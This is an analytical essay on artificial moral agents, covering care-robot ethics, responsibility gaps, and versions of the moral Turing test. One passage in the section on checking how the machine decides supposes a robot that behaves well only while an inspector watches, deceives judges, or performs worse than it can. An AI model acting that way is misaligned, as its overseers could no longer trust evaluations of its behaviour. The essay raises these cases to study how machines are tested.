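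It's less clear that moral competence would make a robot predictable. Winfield says that all robots behave unpredictably because the world does, and he sees no special argument for AMAs in that. Formosa and Ryan themselves compare a plain bomb, which will explode unless it malfunctions, with a weapon that may hold back if it detects a child. The plain bomb is easier to predict but worse. The argument from complexity works only if the robot's moral competence leads to acceptable behaviour in unforeseen cases, and if restricting the robot would sacrifice too much of its usefulness.

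### Safe robots instead of moral ones

Scheutz also argued that the only way to minimise harm to people is to build robots that can detect and resolve moral situations as humans do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find this odd, because people have handled every other dangerous machine by adding a safety feature or keeping it away from places where it could do damage. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and chainsaws are kept out of nurseries. They say that a robot designed not to hurt people should be called a "safe robot". Calling it "moral" suggests that it cares about its users, which may help sales but deceives those users. They propose using safe, reliable machines, even in hospitals, and leaving the moral decisions to people.

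Formosa and Ryan describe three sorts of case in which safety isn't enough. A robot that only avoids harming people won't pull someone out of a river. A robot nurse without enough medicine for all its patients has to decide whose safety comes first. Safety can also conflict with other values, such as when a patient refuses her medicine. Sison and Redín reply that engineers could build a separate rescue robot, and that the other two cases arise only if people leave the decision to the robot.

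If a hospital orders a safe care robot, the manufacturer needs to know what "safe" means. The simplest standard is that the robot must never injure anyone, but this allows both a robot that gives up the first time a patient refuses care and one that repeats its request all night.

The hospital might say instead that the robot should keep patients as healthy as possible. Then it should never accept a refusal, and perhaps should crush the tablet into the patient's yoghurt. This could lead to a case that Fossa imagines. A woman who is very weak from illness, but of sound judgement, decides to stop eating, and her robot goes on feeding her without ever hurting her. Many people would think that she had been wronged, even though nothing unsafe had happened.

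The hospital could also count distress and loss of control as harms. That would improve the robot, but someone would have to decide how much distress is as bad as a missed heart tablet, which is the original moral question again.

Even if the robot referred every refusal to a nurse, it would still need a rule for what counts as a refusal when a patient says "later", turns her head away or is half asleep. It would also need a rule for whether to call the nurse at three in the morning about a refused vitamin pill.

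So nobody can specify "safe" for this job without making moral judgements, but the hospital and the manufacturer, rather than the robot, could make them beforehand and give the robot fixed rules. Alejandro Rosas, who thinks that AMAs will eventually be unavoidable, says the healthcare robots of 2019 needed only such rules. The programmers use ethical principles to write rules of the form "if these are the facts, do this", which makes the robot one of Moor's implicit ethical agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept such a robot, as long as nobody called it moral.

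How well fixed rules work depends on how varied the refusals are and how many nurses are available. The Andersons and Adam Poulsen both point to the shortage of carers, and a robot that called a nurse at every refusal would save little work. Poulsen's compromise is to build in safety first and let the robot adapt its care to each patient within those limits. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls but locks the user out if it is about to collide with something. That seems right for a wheelchair, but putting physical safety first is the mistake in the case of Fossa's patient, so even setting the order of priorities takes moral judgement.

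The choice of word also affects what the hospital measures. If it had asked only for a safe robot, it would count falls, injuries and wrong doses, but it might not count the refusals that the robot overrode. The robot could then handle refusals badly for years without anyone noticing.

### Trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists argue that people will trust robots more if the robots have ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what people would be trusting. Trust in the algorithm requires opening it to inspection, trust in the designers requires a code of conduct, and trust in the development process requires standards and certificates, as with Fairtrade goods. None of these measures requires the robot to reason morally. They also find it inconsistent to say that robots need ethics because their behavior is unpredictable and then to expect people to trust them.

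Erica Neely, a philosopher writing with Poulsen and colleagues, replies that people trust others for how they behave most of the time, even though they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust counts neither for nor against AMAs in general. A robot with ethics might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine, which would make it less trustworthy. Winfield doubts that a robot's ethics would affect trust much. He thinks explanations matter more, and that an elderly woman should be able to ask her robot why it did something, or what it would do if she forgot her medicine.

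Winfield also says that nobody can know without field trials. He is right that this is a question for experiments, and a later section describes some. But even a robot that everyone trusted might not deserve that trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people accept phones that track them, which doesn't make the tracking acceptable.

The film *Robot & Frank* (2012) illustrates the argument about misuse. A retired burglar persuades his robot to help him return to burglary, which a robot with morals could refuse to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that it's often unclear what counts as misuse, and that such a robot would restrict people's freedom. They describe a woman who has had a few drinks and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car won't start because of its breathalyser. They also ask whether a robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine.

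The first example can support either side. Formosa and Ryan observe that an ordinary breathalyser can't take the violence into account, whereas an AMA could at least try. Poulsen defends AMAs but would never turn a breathalyser into one, because its whole purpose is safety.

The defenders disagree further about the wine. Formosa and Ryan say that a relative would usually fetch it, out of respect for the person's choice. Neely says it depends on what the robot is for. A robot the person has accepted as a guardian of their health should probably refuse, one that only provides physical help should fetch the glass, and in palliative care the damage to health hardly matters. The Andersons would have the robot contact the doctor if the doctor had asked to hear about heavy drinking. Poulsen always puts wellbeing before pleasure.

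Formosa and Ryan call such problems "complexities to be dealt with", and researchers can reasonably treat them that way. A company about to sell the robot has less freedom, because it must set a policy on wine or decide who will. Ethical robots also create a new risk of misuse. Winfield and a colleague found that changing less than a line of code could make an ethical robot aggressive.

### Better judges than people

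In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips wrote that few people live as flawless moral saints, but that a robot could. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further in 2001, suggesting that humans, whom he considered immoral by nature, should leave the planet to better machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued more narrowly that robot soldiers would not rape or pillage.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think these claims assume too much. Someone has to know which judgements are right to say that a machine judges better than people, and philosophers have serious objections to every account of how anyone could know. Moral judgement may require emotions, in which case a machine without them would judge worse. Even if machines did judge better, people might lose the ability to make moral decisions for themselves, a loss the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Aristotle thought that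 a good life requires practice in making such decisions.

Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a car that must either hit a tree and kill its passenger or carry on and kill a child. A human driver would act on instinct, but a computer might have time to weigh the moral considerations, and they say this is better than not weighing them, whatever the truth about objective morality. But a car that uses that time to apply a bad principle isn't obviously better than a driver who swerves without thinking. People need some standard to tell a good principle from a bad one, though perhaps not the objective truths that van Wynsberghe and Robbins have in mind.

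A better reply, from Rosas, is that people mostly fail morally because they are tempted to favour themselves, their relatives or their own group, and only rarely because they don't know the rules. Hardly anyone would dismiss human rights as a fiction just because philosophers disagree about the foundations of ethics. Where people agree that something is wrong and do it anyway, a machine without the temptation might well do better, and an inspector could check whether it did. A care robot has no use for a patient's painkillers, so it is unlikely to steal them. It is much harder to establish whether the robot judges refusals better than the nurse, because good nurses disagree about them. Winfield, who has tested simple robots on dilemmas, says it is a fallacy that robots resolve them better than humans do.

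The defenders are less convincing about deskilling. Poulsen recalls Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and says that nobody has shown it to be true. Neely points out that people who own calculators still do some arithmetic themselves. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously, especially in care work, but think people could stay in practice through their relationships, literature and even video games. Sison and Redín doubt that these are all equally good practice. Neither side offers evidence that people lose or keep their moral skills after handing decisions to a machine.

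### What building them might teach

Gips also hoped that programming ethical theories into computers would reveal the theories' hidden assumptions, and that people would learn to behave better as a result. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that these theories have little to do with how people make moral judgements, which depend on emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant details of the situation.

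That objection assumes that the point is only to understand human psychology, but Formosa and Ryan also have philosophy in mind. Philosophers have long argued about whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm, and attempts to do it are evidence on that question. Formosa and Ryan also cite the Andersons, whose program derived a principle of medical ethics from experts' judgements. The Andersons say nobody had stated that principle before. Winfield treats his own robots as scientific models of simple moral behaviour and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "what I cannot create, I do not understand".

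Sison and Redín reply that people could perhaps learn the same things in other ways. That may be true, but it is true of most research. The bigger problem is that the argument supports building AMAs in laboratories but gives no reason to put one on a hospital ward. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins exempted academic study from their moratorium, so the two sides largely agree on this point.

### Who answers for the robot

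In 2019, Stephen Cave and colleagues set out four risks of machine ethics, though they thought there were good initial reasons to pursue it. A moral machine could fail, or someone could corrupt it. It could impose one set of values on people who hold others. Its makers could create a moral patient without meaning to. And people could stop taking responsibility for decisions they had passed to machines.

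The care robot illustrates the worry about values, because a manufacturer that sold the same model everywhere would decide for thousands of wards at once how much a patient's refusal counts. Formosa and Ryan reply that people also have to act despite moral disagreement, and that there is already broad agreement on the principles of medical ethics. The Andersons would not let a machine act on its own where there is no consensus about the right behaviour. Their rule would prevent much of the harm, but it would also keep machines out of many of the dilemmas that defenders of AMAs use to argue that safety isn't enough. Poulsen would let the robot adapt to each patient's values, and reports that a care robot designed to do this proved acceptable and usable in a study with 102 participants.

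The best-known version of the responsibility problem comes from Robert Sparrow's 2007 article on autonomous weapons. He imagined such a weapon deliberately bombing soldiers who had surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and they didn't control what it later learned. The commander who sent it didn't choose this target. The weapon itself can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using the weapon would be wrong.

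Formosa and Ryan think law and convention can fill such gaps. One proposal would make everyone who uses a driverless car pay a tax or buy insurance to cover the harm the cars do. Another treats robot owners like dog owners, who may be partly responsible for a bite although they don't fully control the dog. Formosa and Ryan admit that compulsory insurance may leave what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, because some people want to see a particular person punished.

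Insurance determines who will pay the family of a dead patient, but not who did wrong. Sparrow was concerned with blame for war crimes, which insurance cannot remove. The problem is less serious on a hospital ward, where many families might be satisfied with compensation, an apology from the hospital and a repaired robot. Sison and Redín doubt that there is always a gap in responsibility. A person who ignores the instructions and sits in the back of a driverless car is responsible for the crash that follows, even though nobody wanted it. If a careful driver crashes, the designers may be at fault.

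Any machine that learns and acts on its own can do harm that no person chose, even if its makers describe it as merely safe. Responsibility gaps can therefore arise whether or not a machine reasons morally. They are a reason to keep people in charge of machines generally, but they give little reason to prefer an autonomous robot without ethics to one with ethics.

### Objections from Kant and Aristotle

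Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that building a Kantian machine would break Kant's principles. Kant held that nobody may treat a rational being merely as a means, and that moral agents act freely. Engineers would build the machine to do a job for them and design it so that it could only follow the moral law. If the machine could apply Kant's principles, it would have to conclude that the engineers had been wrong to build it. In 2012 Tonkens made a similar argument about machines with virtues. As Sison and Redín quote him, people who built them only to perform certain tasks "would not be behaving virtuously towards the virtuous machines".

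Formosa and Ryan consider the objection that robots would be slaves. They answer that a machine with a narrow moral ability, such as a car that counts pedestrians before it swerves, has no moral status, so using it wrongs nobody. A conscious machine would have rights, but they think this is a reason to treat it well, not a reason to avoid making it, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is not a reason to avoid having them.

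The comparison with children is weak, because parents don't usually have a child to do a particular job. The appeal to consciousness is also hard to reconcile with Kant, who based the special status of persons on reason rather than feeling. Semler's imaginary robot, which acts for moral reasons but feels nothing, would be a serious problem for a Kantian who wanted to use it as a tool. A robot that only followed a procedure based on Kant, with no reasons of its own, wouldn't raise this problem, but it wouldn't be a Kantian moral agent either. Tonkens's objection therefore has little force against today's simpler machines, but it would gain force as engineers came closer to building the Kantian agent he describes.

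Sison and Redín argue from Aristotle that no machine could be a moral agent. A voluntary act starts in the agent, who knows what the act is for. A machine gets its goals and instructions from people, so it never acts voluntarily. They also use Aristotle's distinction between making and doing. The quality of a chair doesn't depend on its maker's motives. But a millionaire politician who gives to the poor for a photograph has not been generous, because the reason for the gift is part of what makes it good. What machines do counts as making, so people should judge them by what they produce.

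Sison and Redín's claim that a machine can only follow its algorithm needs more support now that developers train models whose rules they neither write nor fully understand. But even if they are right that the care robot is just a tool, the hospital will want one that handles refusals well. They welcome Formosa and Ryan's advice to judge each use of a machine separately. The remaining disagreement is about who should make the final decision. Sison and Redín ask what anyone gains by giving moral decisions to machines that can't take responsibility for them, however fast the machines are. Speed is a good reason to let the machine decide in a car half a second from a crash, but a poor one in a care home, where a refusal can usually wait ten minutes for a nurse.

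### Where researchers stand

These writers don't represent the whole field. In *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, Martinho and colleagues (2021) used Q-methodology to map what scholars think. They asked people who had published in ethics to sort 45 statements about AMAs on a scale from −5 to +5. Each point on the scale had a fixed number of places, with only three at each end and more towards the middle. A statistical analysis then grouped participants who had sorted the statements similarly and produced a typical ranking for each group.

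The study found five viewpoints. People with the first strongly favour artificial moral agents and see them as a necessary part of technological progress. Those with the second doubt that anyone can reduce ethics to an algorithm and want people to check machines for transparency, accountability and predictability. Those with the third worry most about powerful machines that are indifferent to human values, and think machines should be uncertain about morality. Those with the fourth deny that computers understand enough to make any moral assessments. Those with the fifth expect machines to be better moral agents than humans, because machines are free of irrationality and temptation.

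The statements cover most of the reasons for building AMAs, so the rankings show which reasons each group finds convincing.

| Statement, shortened | In favour of AMAs | Check the machines | Keep machines uncertain | Computers can't judge | Machines will be better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines capable of ethical reasoning are unavoidable | +5 | −4 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| AMAs prevent machines from hurting people | −1 | −3 | −4 | −2 | +4 |
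| Machines need moral competence because nobody can know what they will do in new situations | +3 | +1 | +4 | +4 | +2 |
| AMAs increase public trust | +4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Machines will be better moral agents than humans | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | +4 |
| Building them will improve our understanding of morality | +5 | +2 | +3 | −3 | +5 |
| We need safe, law-abiding machines, not full ethical agents | −3 | +3 | −2 | +4 | −3 |
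| Safety features, codes, certification and limits on use are enough to ensure that machines won't hurt people | −4 | −2 | −5 | −4 | −3 |

The argument from complexity is the only one of these reasons that every group ranked above the midpoint. Even the group that thinks computers can't make moral assessments gave it +4, perhaps because they read the statement as a warning about using such machines at all. The arguments about trust, harm and superior judgement each appealed to only one group.

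Participants had to fill every place on the scale, so a score shows how they ranked a statement against the others and doesn't directly measure agreement. One participant noticed too late that a statement they strongly agreed with had ended up at −5. The method identifies patterns of opinion but doesn't show how common each one is. The researchers collected these opinions before chatbots became widespread.

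All five groups rejected the claim that safety measures are enough, including the two that would rather have safe machines than full ethical agents. This supports AMAs less than it seems to, because the statement says the measures would "ensure" that machines hurt nobody. One participant who favours AMAs rejected it by comparing robots with airliners, which have become much safer over the decades but still occasionally crash. The participant also rejected the claim that AMAs would prevent harm, since in some situations someone will be hurt whatever the machine does.

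## Why behaving like a human is not good enough

Researchers who want to build artificial moral agents still have to decide how well the machines must behave. An obvious answer is "as well as people do". In their paper of 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser argued against it in four steps:

1. People often act wrongly.
2. A machine that faithfully imitates people will therefore often act wrongly too.
3. People put up with some wrongs from each other that they may not accept from a machine.
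4. So a machine that behaves like a person may not behave well enough.

They suspected that moral perfection is also beyond any computer. If so, an acceptable machine has to be better than people but can't be perfect, and the range between human behavior and perfection is wide.

Hardly anyone would dispute that people often act wrongly. Nurses forget to go back to patients, tell convenient lies and lose their tempers.

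Whether the machine inherits these faults depends on whom it imitates. An engineer could give a care robot fewer faults to copy by training it only on the decisions of the kindest nurse on the ward, or only on decisions that a panel had approved. Developers do something similar when they train language models on ratings of their answers. But a robot trained this way no longer imitates people in general, because somebody had to use a standard other than "what people do" to pick out the good behaviour.

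The argument depends mostly on the claim that people will tolerate less from machines. Allen, Varner and Zinser expected people to be less forgiving of a machine that calculates and then hurts someone than of a person who does the same. This prediction is plausible, but people's reactions can be unreasonable, as when travellers fear flying more than driving. A stricter standard is justified only if some difference between the robot and the nurse makes the same mistake less acceptable from the robot. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, think it reasonable to demand more of robots because people want reliable machines that don't get distracted. But hospitals want nurses to be reliable and attentive too, so this doesn't justify a stricter standard for robots.

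### Reasons for a stricter standard

One difference is that somebody chooses how a robot behaves. Nobody designed the nurse's short temper, and the hospital has to hire from the people who apply. But a manufacturer that knows its robot snaps at patients, and could fix the fault with a week's work, has chosen to sell a rude robot. This is a good reason to be stricter with robots, but only about faults that the makers know about and can remove at a reasonable cost. When nobody has found a fault, or nobody knows how to train it away, the makers can only choose whether to sell the robot at all, and the right choice depends partly on how good the alternative is.

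Scale doesn't seem to be another reason to expect more of robots than of nurses, because nurses' mistakes also add up across wards. Suppose one model of robot works on ten thousand wards, each of which deals with a hundred refusals. If robots misjudge three refusals in every hundred, they will misjudge 30,000 in total. If nurses misjudge ten in every hundred, they would misjudge 100,000 on the same wards.

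Copying is a better reason than scale for holding robots to a higher standard than humans. Nurses make different mistakes, so a colleague on the next shift may notice what the first one missed, but ten thousand copies of a robot all make the same mistakes. If the robot doesn't recognise polite refusals, it will miss them on every ward, and a second robot won't catch the error. A bad software update could cause a year's worth of mistakes in one night. But the manufacturer can also correct a fault in every robot at once, which nobody can do with nurses. Copying therefore justifies being strict about mistakes that people can't undo and mistakes that keep affecting the same patients, but not about every small lapse.

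*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) holds that an artificial agent deserves no praise if outside humans supplied all its rules and all the mechanisms that supply those rules. According to the paper, this is true of foreseeable machines, so humans carry all the responsibility for what these machines do. Some people would argue that a robot must meet a higher standard because there is nobody to blame when it goes wrong, but the paper's view implies that humans are to blame.

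A patient who misses a heart tablet is just as ill whether or not her family can blame someone. Blame matters mostly for its effects. A nurse, for example, is careful partly because she could lose her job. Lemley and Casey, in *Remedies for Robots*, point out that legal remedies compensate victims but can also express moral judgement, punish and deter, and that all these aims are harder to achieve when the wrongdoer is a robot. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for building robots that respond to blame, since they will sometimes get things wrong. A robot that changed its behaviour after a complaint would be more useful than one that didn't, though it might not satisfy a family that wanted someone to feel sorry.

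If fear of blame can't make the robot careful, the hospital needs a substitute, such as making the manufacturer pay for any harm or inspecting the robot before it starts work. This is a reason to check robots more thoroughly than nurses, but not a reason to require a robot that passes to make fewer mistakes than a nurse.

Another reason is that people forgive the nurse's lapses out of kindness, because she was tired or frightened and because they will need forgiveness themselves one day. They don't mean that the lapse was acceptable for the patient. The robot isn't tired and doesn't need the kindness. On this view, the robot is held to the same standard as the nurse, without the allowance for human weakness.

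### From imitation to comparison

Allen, Varner and Zinser also looked for a test that a machine could take. They started from a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which. Machines can now do well at this game, at least in short conversations. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave three AI systems suitable prompts and found that participants picked out the human no better than by guessing.

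The moral Turing test (MTT) is a Turing test in which the conversation is restricted to morality. If judges can't identify the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent. The test is attractive because nobody has to settle which ethical theory is correct, since the machine only has to talk about right and wrong as people do.

How well someone talks about morality is a poor guide to how well they behave. In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) distinguish calling an act right or wrong from performing it, and observe that someone can be good at saying people should help each other yet never help anyone. A Kantian might not mind the emphasis on talk, because Kant cared about the reasoning behind an act, but a utilitarian would want to know what the machine did.

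The conversational test also penalizes honesty. Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, notes that a judge might ask "Are you a machine?" The question has no moral content, but the answer is either the truth or a lie. A machine that answers truthfully would fail at once, so only one that lies or dodges the question can pass.

Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore considered a version of the test based on actions. Judges read paired descriptions of morally significant things a human and a machine have actually done, with identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judges identify it more often than they would by chance. In the ward example, one description might be of a carer who woke a patient to argue about a vitamin pill, and the other of a carer who let her sleep.

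Thomas and Hussain object that a description of an act isn't an act. The objection is less serious than they suggest, because the descriptions are of real events. But whoever writes them has to decide what to mention. "The carer accepted the patient's refusal" would seem fine to a reader who wasn't told that the patient was half asleep.

Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves noticed a more serious problem, which is that a machine could fail by being too good. If the robot never snapped at anyone, judges would soon identify it as the machine. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, suspect that something like this happened when they ran a version of the test. If a robot kept failing for this reason, an engineer could help it pass by making it a little ruder.

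In their last version, the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), judges read the same kind of pairs but say whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if the judges don't choose it as the less moral one significantly more often than they choose the human. It no longer has to imitate a human, so it can pass even if the judges recognise it.

The comparison brings back the disagreements that the MTT was supposed to avoid. A judge who thinks it kind to hide tablets in a confused patient's food will mark down a robot that tells the patient the truth.

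The result also depends on which human the machine is compared with. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) set the standard for a healthcare robot by surveying 422 primary-school pupils in Seoul, aged about ten. The children read about Aimer, a robot that fetches sweets for a boy with bad teeth because he tells it to. His family press a "dislike" button, so the next day it refuses the same order, and it also refuses to take sweets from the neighbours in secret. The children said what they would do in Aimer's place and why. The researchers placed the children's moral development somewhere between obeying orders and responding to rewards and punishments, and proposed that a healthcare robot that responded at a similar level would pass. That standard is too low for a robot that might handle medicine, a job no hospital would give a ten-year-old.

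### Ten wrongs against three

Suppose a nurse and a robot each handle the same 100 refusals. The nurse acts wrongly in 10 cases and the robot in 3 others, so both behave acceptably in the remaining 87.

In the imitation test on actions, a judge who has the complete records of both the human and the robot, and who knows that robots tend to behave better, will correctly say that the better record is the robot's. The robot then fails the test because it behaved better than the human.

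The judge's task is harder if she sees only one pair at a time. If she guesses that the better-behaved carer is the robot, she will be right in the 10 cases where the nurse went wrong and wrong in the 3 where the robot did. In the other 87 she can only guess at random, which should give her 43 or 44 more right answers. Her total of about 53.5 out of 100 is so close to chance that she would need many hundreds of pairs to show that she wasn't just lucky. She can eventually identify the robot by its good behaviour, but how soon depends on how much she can see.

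In the comparative test, the judges rate the robot less moral in 3 pairs and the nurse less moral in 10, so the robot passes easily.

The pass rule is laxer than it sounds, though. The robot fails only if the judges choose it *significantly* more often than the nurse, and with 100 cases that takes a large difference. Under a common statistical convention (a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level), a robot could act wrongly in 19 cases to the nurse's 10 and still pass. A test with fewer cases would be even easier to pass. When a company compares a new drug with an old one, regulators deal with the same problem by making the company show that the new drug isn't much worse. A hospital could ask the same of a robot's manufacturer.

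Suppose one of the robot's three wrongs leads to a death. A patient with a high fever refuses her heart medicine. The fever has left her too confused to decide, but the robot accepts the refusal and tells nobody, and she dies in the night. The robot's other two wrongs and all ten of the nurse's are small, such as a sharp word, a needless call to the doctor, or a forgotten promise to come back. The robot still passes by 3 to 10, because the judges say only which carer was less moral, not by how much.

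The hospital could give the wrongs different weights. If a small wrong counts as 1 and a death as *w*, the nurse's total is 10 and the robot's is 2 + *w*, so the robot does worse if *w* is greater than 8. Almost everyone thinks a death is worse than eight sharp words. It is much harder to say how many nights of avoidable pain are as bad as a death, and some philosophers deny that any number of small wrongs adds up to a terrible one.

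Moor's ethical competence test partly achieves this. As Antipov describes it, the test uses hypothetical scenarios that need more than a yes or no answer, and examiners rate the responses on a scale from less preferable to more ethical. Ratings provide more information than just choosing the worse agent, but whoever draws up the scale still has to decide how bad each response is.

The totals would also look the same if all the patients the robot wronged had dementia. And one death in 100 cases is weak evidence of how often the robot kills. The true rate might be one in twenty or one in three thousand. A record of no deaths wouldn't prove much either, since a robot that causes one avoidable death in every thousand refusals has about a 90 per cent chance of causing none in a hundred.

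### Checking how the machine decides

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) think imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine, even when the judges look at actions rather than talk. A machine could pass such a test by deceiving the judges or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning. It could also pass while behaving worse than it is able to.

A robot on the ward that recognised an inspection might be patient with refusals only while the inspector was there. A robot that gave patients time only to avoid complaints might stop when it met a patient who never complained. And a robot that remembers every earlier refusal and never gets tired ought to do better than a nurse, so it shouldn't pass by merely equalling her.

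*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* recounts an extreme case of bad reasoning imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, a machine that stores the first few minutes of every likely conversation in a gigantic table. It looks up each reply instead of working it out. A care robot built this way would handle every refusal in its table perfectly, but nobody could guess how it would respond to one that wasn't there.

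Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Engineers would build the robot to represent its norms explicitly and reason from them in a form that people can inspect, then check that this reasoning reliably determines what the robot does. For example, the care robot might be required to tell a nurse whenever a confused patient refuses a medicine. An engineer could check every path in the decision procedure for one where the robot tells nobody. This could reveal a fatal gap before anyone died, and it covers the rare cases that a hundred trials would probably miss.

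Verification can't show that the norms are good, however, so the hospital would still have to argue about what they should be. It also depends on the facts as the robot records them. If the robot records the feverish patient as of sound mind, a verified procedure will still accept her refusal, and she will die. And the proposal suits machines that reason from explicit norms, but a language model contains no list of norms for an engineer to check, so a hospital that wants to use one has to rely largely on tests of its behaviour.

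Gerdes and Øhrstrøm defend such tests by arguing that performance is all anyone can go by in judging either humans or robots. People call a woman generous because she behaves generously. That is a fair description of how a hospital judges nurses, but it is less true of robots, because engineers can look inside them and change what they find. Even when engineers don't understand everything they see, they can run the same robot through the same case a thousand times, which would be impractical with a nurse.

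Some defend the test for a more modest purpose. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) accepts that the MTT may not help people develop genuine moral agents but suggests that it could still help them align machines with their values. Antipov likewise concludes that the test can demonstrate a machine's ethical safety but can't prove that it is a moral agent. Both positions are reasonable as long as "safety" means safety in the situations that the judges saw. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who favour the test, expect that people will always be able to find special cases where a robot fails outside the setting it was designed for.

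### Whether passing is enough

The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn makes a stronger claim for the test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), defending it as a good sufficiency test for whether an AI acts morally. Passing is enough to show that an AI acts morally, but an AI that fails can still act morally. This deals with the machine that fails because judges recognise it as better than a person.

A sufficiency test must avoid false positives, which are machines that pass but shouldn't. Diane Proudfoot attacked Bohn's proposal on this point in a reply the same year. As Antipov summarises the objection, a machine might pass because its programmer was cunning or the judge was gullible.

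Bohn answered Proudfoot in a three-page note, *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). According to Antipov, Bohn thinks the test detects artificial morality, not natural morality. Antipov describes artificial morality as human morality reduced to rules and principles that a machine can process.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the machine has no conscience, but it doesn't address the worry that the judge was wrong about how the machine would behave. A robot that impresses a panel for an hour and then ignores refusals for a year doesn't have artificial morality either. Organisers could make such cases rarer by using more judges, watching for longer and visiting unannounced, but they couldn't rule them out. A hospital should worry more about false positives than false negatives, because putting a bad robot on the ward is worse than leaving a good one unused.

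Bohn also asks a different question from Allen, Varner and Zinser. Bohn asks whether an AI can act morally at all. A nurse who acts wrongly in 10 cases out of 100 can obviously act morally, since she acts well in the other 90. Allen, Varner and Zinser asked whether a machine with her record would be acceptable. A machine could pass Bohn's test and still not be good enough for them.

### Right for a robot, wrong for a person

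Every version of the test uses human conduct as the standard to match or beat. In "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017), Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that a robot should sometimes do what would be wrong for a person to do.

Most deontologists hold that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save two others. Talbot and colleagues point out that bans like this apply to agents. They think robots lack the mental capacities that agency requires, so the bans apply to a robot no more than to a falling tree. If a tree has to fall on somebody, it is better that it falls on one person than on two, and nobody thinks the tree has duties to the one. On this view, a robot's behavior can be judged only by its results, so robots should behave as consequentialism requires, even if consequentialism is false as a theory of how people should behave.

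They don't conclude that people should always build such robots. The bans do apply to the builders, who are agents, so it can be wrong to build a robot even if it will do exactly what it should.

The care robot shows how much this qualification matters. A patient's right to refuse a medicine limits what other people may do to her. If the robot isn't an agent, it can't violate that right, and it should hold her down if that would have the best results. She could reasonably object that the hospital had forced her to take the medicine. The hospital's duties extend to the machines it installs, so the argument gives the hospital very little extra freedom.

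The argument also depends on robots not being agents. If engineers could build Semler's robot, which acts for moral reasons but feels nothing, the ordinary bans would presumably apply to it. And no one should want a robot to act on its predictions of results until those predictions are good.

Even so, Talbot and colleagues expose a weakness in the comparative test. A judge who reads that a carer sacrificed one patient to save two will mark that carer down, even if the act would be right for a robot. She can't take into account whether the carer is a human or a robot, because the organisers have removed that information.

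Human and robot duties can also differ in ways that don't depend on any theory of agency. A nurse who stays out of a burning room does nothing wrong, because nobody has a duty to sacrifice their life. A robot that would lose only its casing ought to go in, so it would behave badly if it stayed out as the nurse did. LaChat worried that Asimov's laws would force robots to be heroes, but risking damage isn't heroic for a machine that doesn't care about being damaged.

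### Four possible standards

A hospital could require its robot to behave as well as the average human, to behave as well as the best human, to commit no serious wrongs, or to be morally perfect. The table shows whether the robot with three wrongs in 100 cases meets each standard if the average nurse commits ten small wrongs and the best nurse commits two.

| Standard | Robot with three small wrongs | Robot with two small wrongs and a death | Main difficulty |
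|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Passes | Passes on totals, fails once the death has a realistic weight | Deciding which humans to average |
| Best human | Fails | Fails | Nobody is best at everything |
| No serious wrongs | Passes | Fails | Rare wrongs take a very long test to detect |
| Moral perfection | Fails | Fails | Nobody knows the right answer in every case |

The case for using the average human as the standard is that patients are better off with a robot that behaves better than the nurse. If the hospital turns down the robot that commits three small wrongs and keeps the nurse, patients suffer ten wrongs instead of three. The victims of an overly strict standard are hard to see, because nobody files a complaint about not having had a robot. On a ward that can't find enough night staff, the alternative to the robot may be no carer at all, and then even a robot somewhat worse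 than the average nurse might help.

The average has to be that of competent nurses, though, and the hospital has to consider how serious the wrongs are as well as how many there are. It also shouldn't let the manufacturer leave known faults in place just because the robot behaves better than the nurse. That would ignore the best reason for expecting more of machines, which is that people choose how to make them.

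The best human is a less definite standard than it sounds, because the nurse who is best with frightened patients may be careless with records. If the standard is the best response anyone gives in each situation, no actual person meets it. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm come close to this standard when they say the comparative test aims to find out which agent is "unfailingly more moral". By that measure, the robot with three wrongs isn't better than the average nurse, because she did better in three cases.

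A ban on serious wrongs fits the worry about copied errors, since it is strictest about irreversible harm. Someone would have to list those wrongs, and they could not simply list bad outcomes, because a patient with a clear mind who refuses her heart tablets may die without anyone having wronged her.

The hospital also cannot insist that the robot never commit a serious wrong, because no amount of testing could establish that. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot commits a serious wrong in fewer than one refusal in 10,000, the hospital would need to observe about 30,000 refusals with no serious wrongs. Checking the robot's reasoning, as Arnold and Scheutz recommend, would be most useful here.

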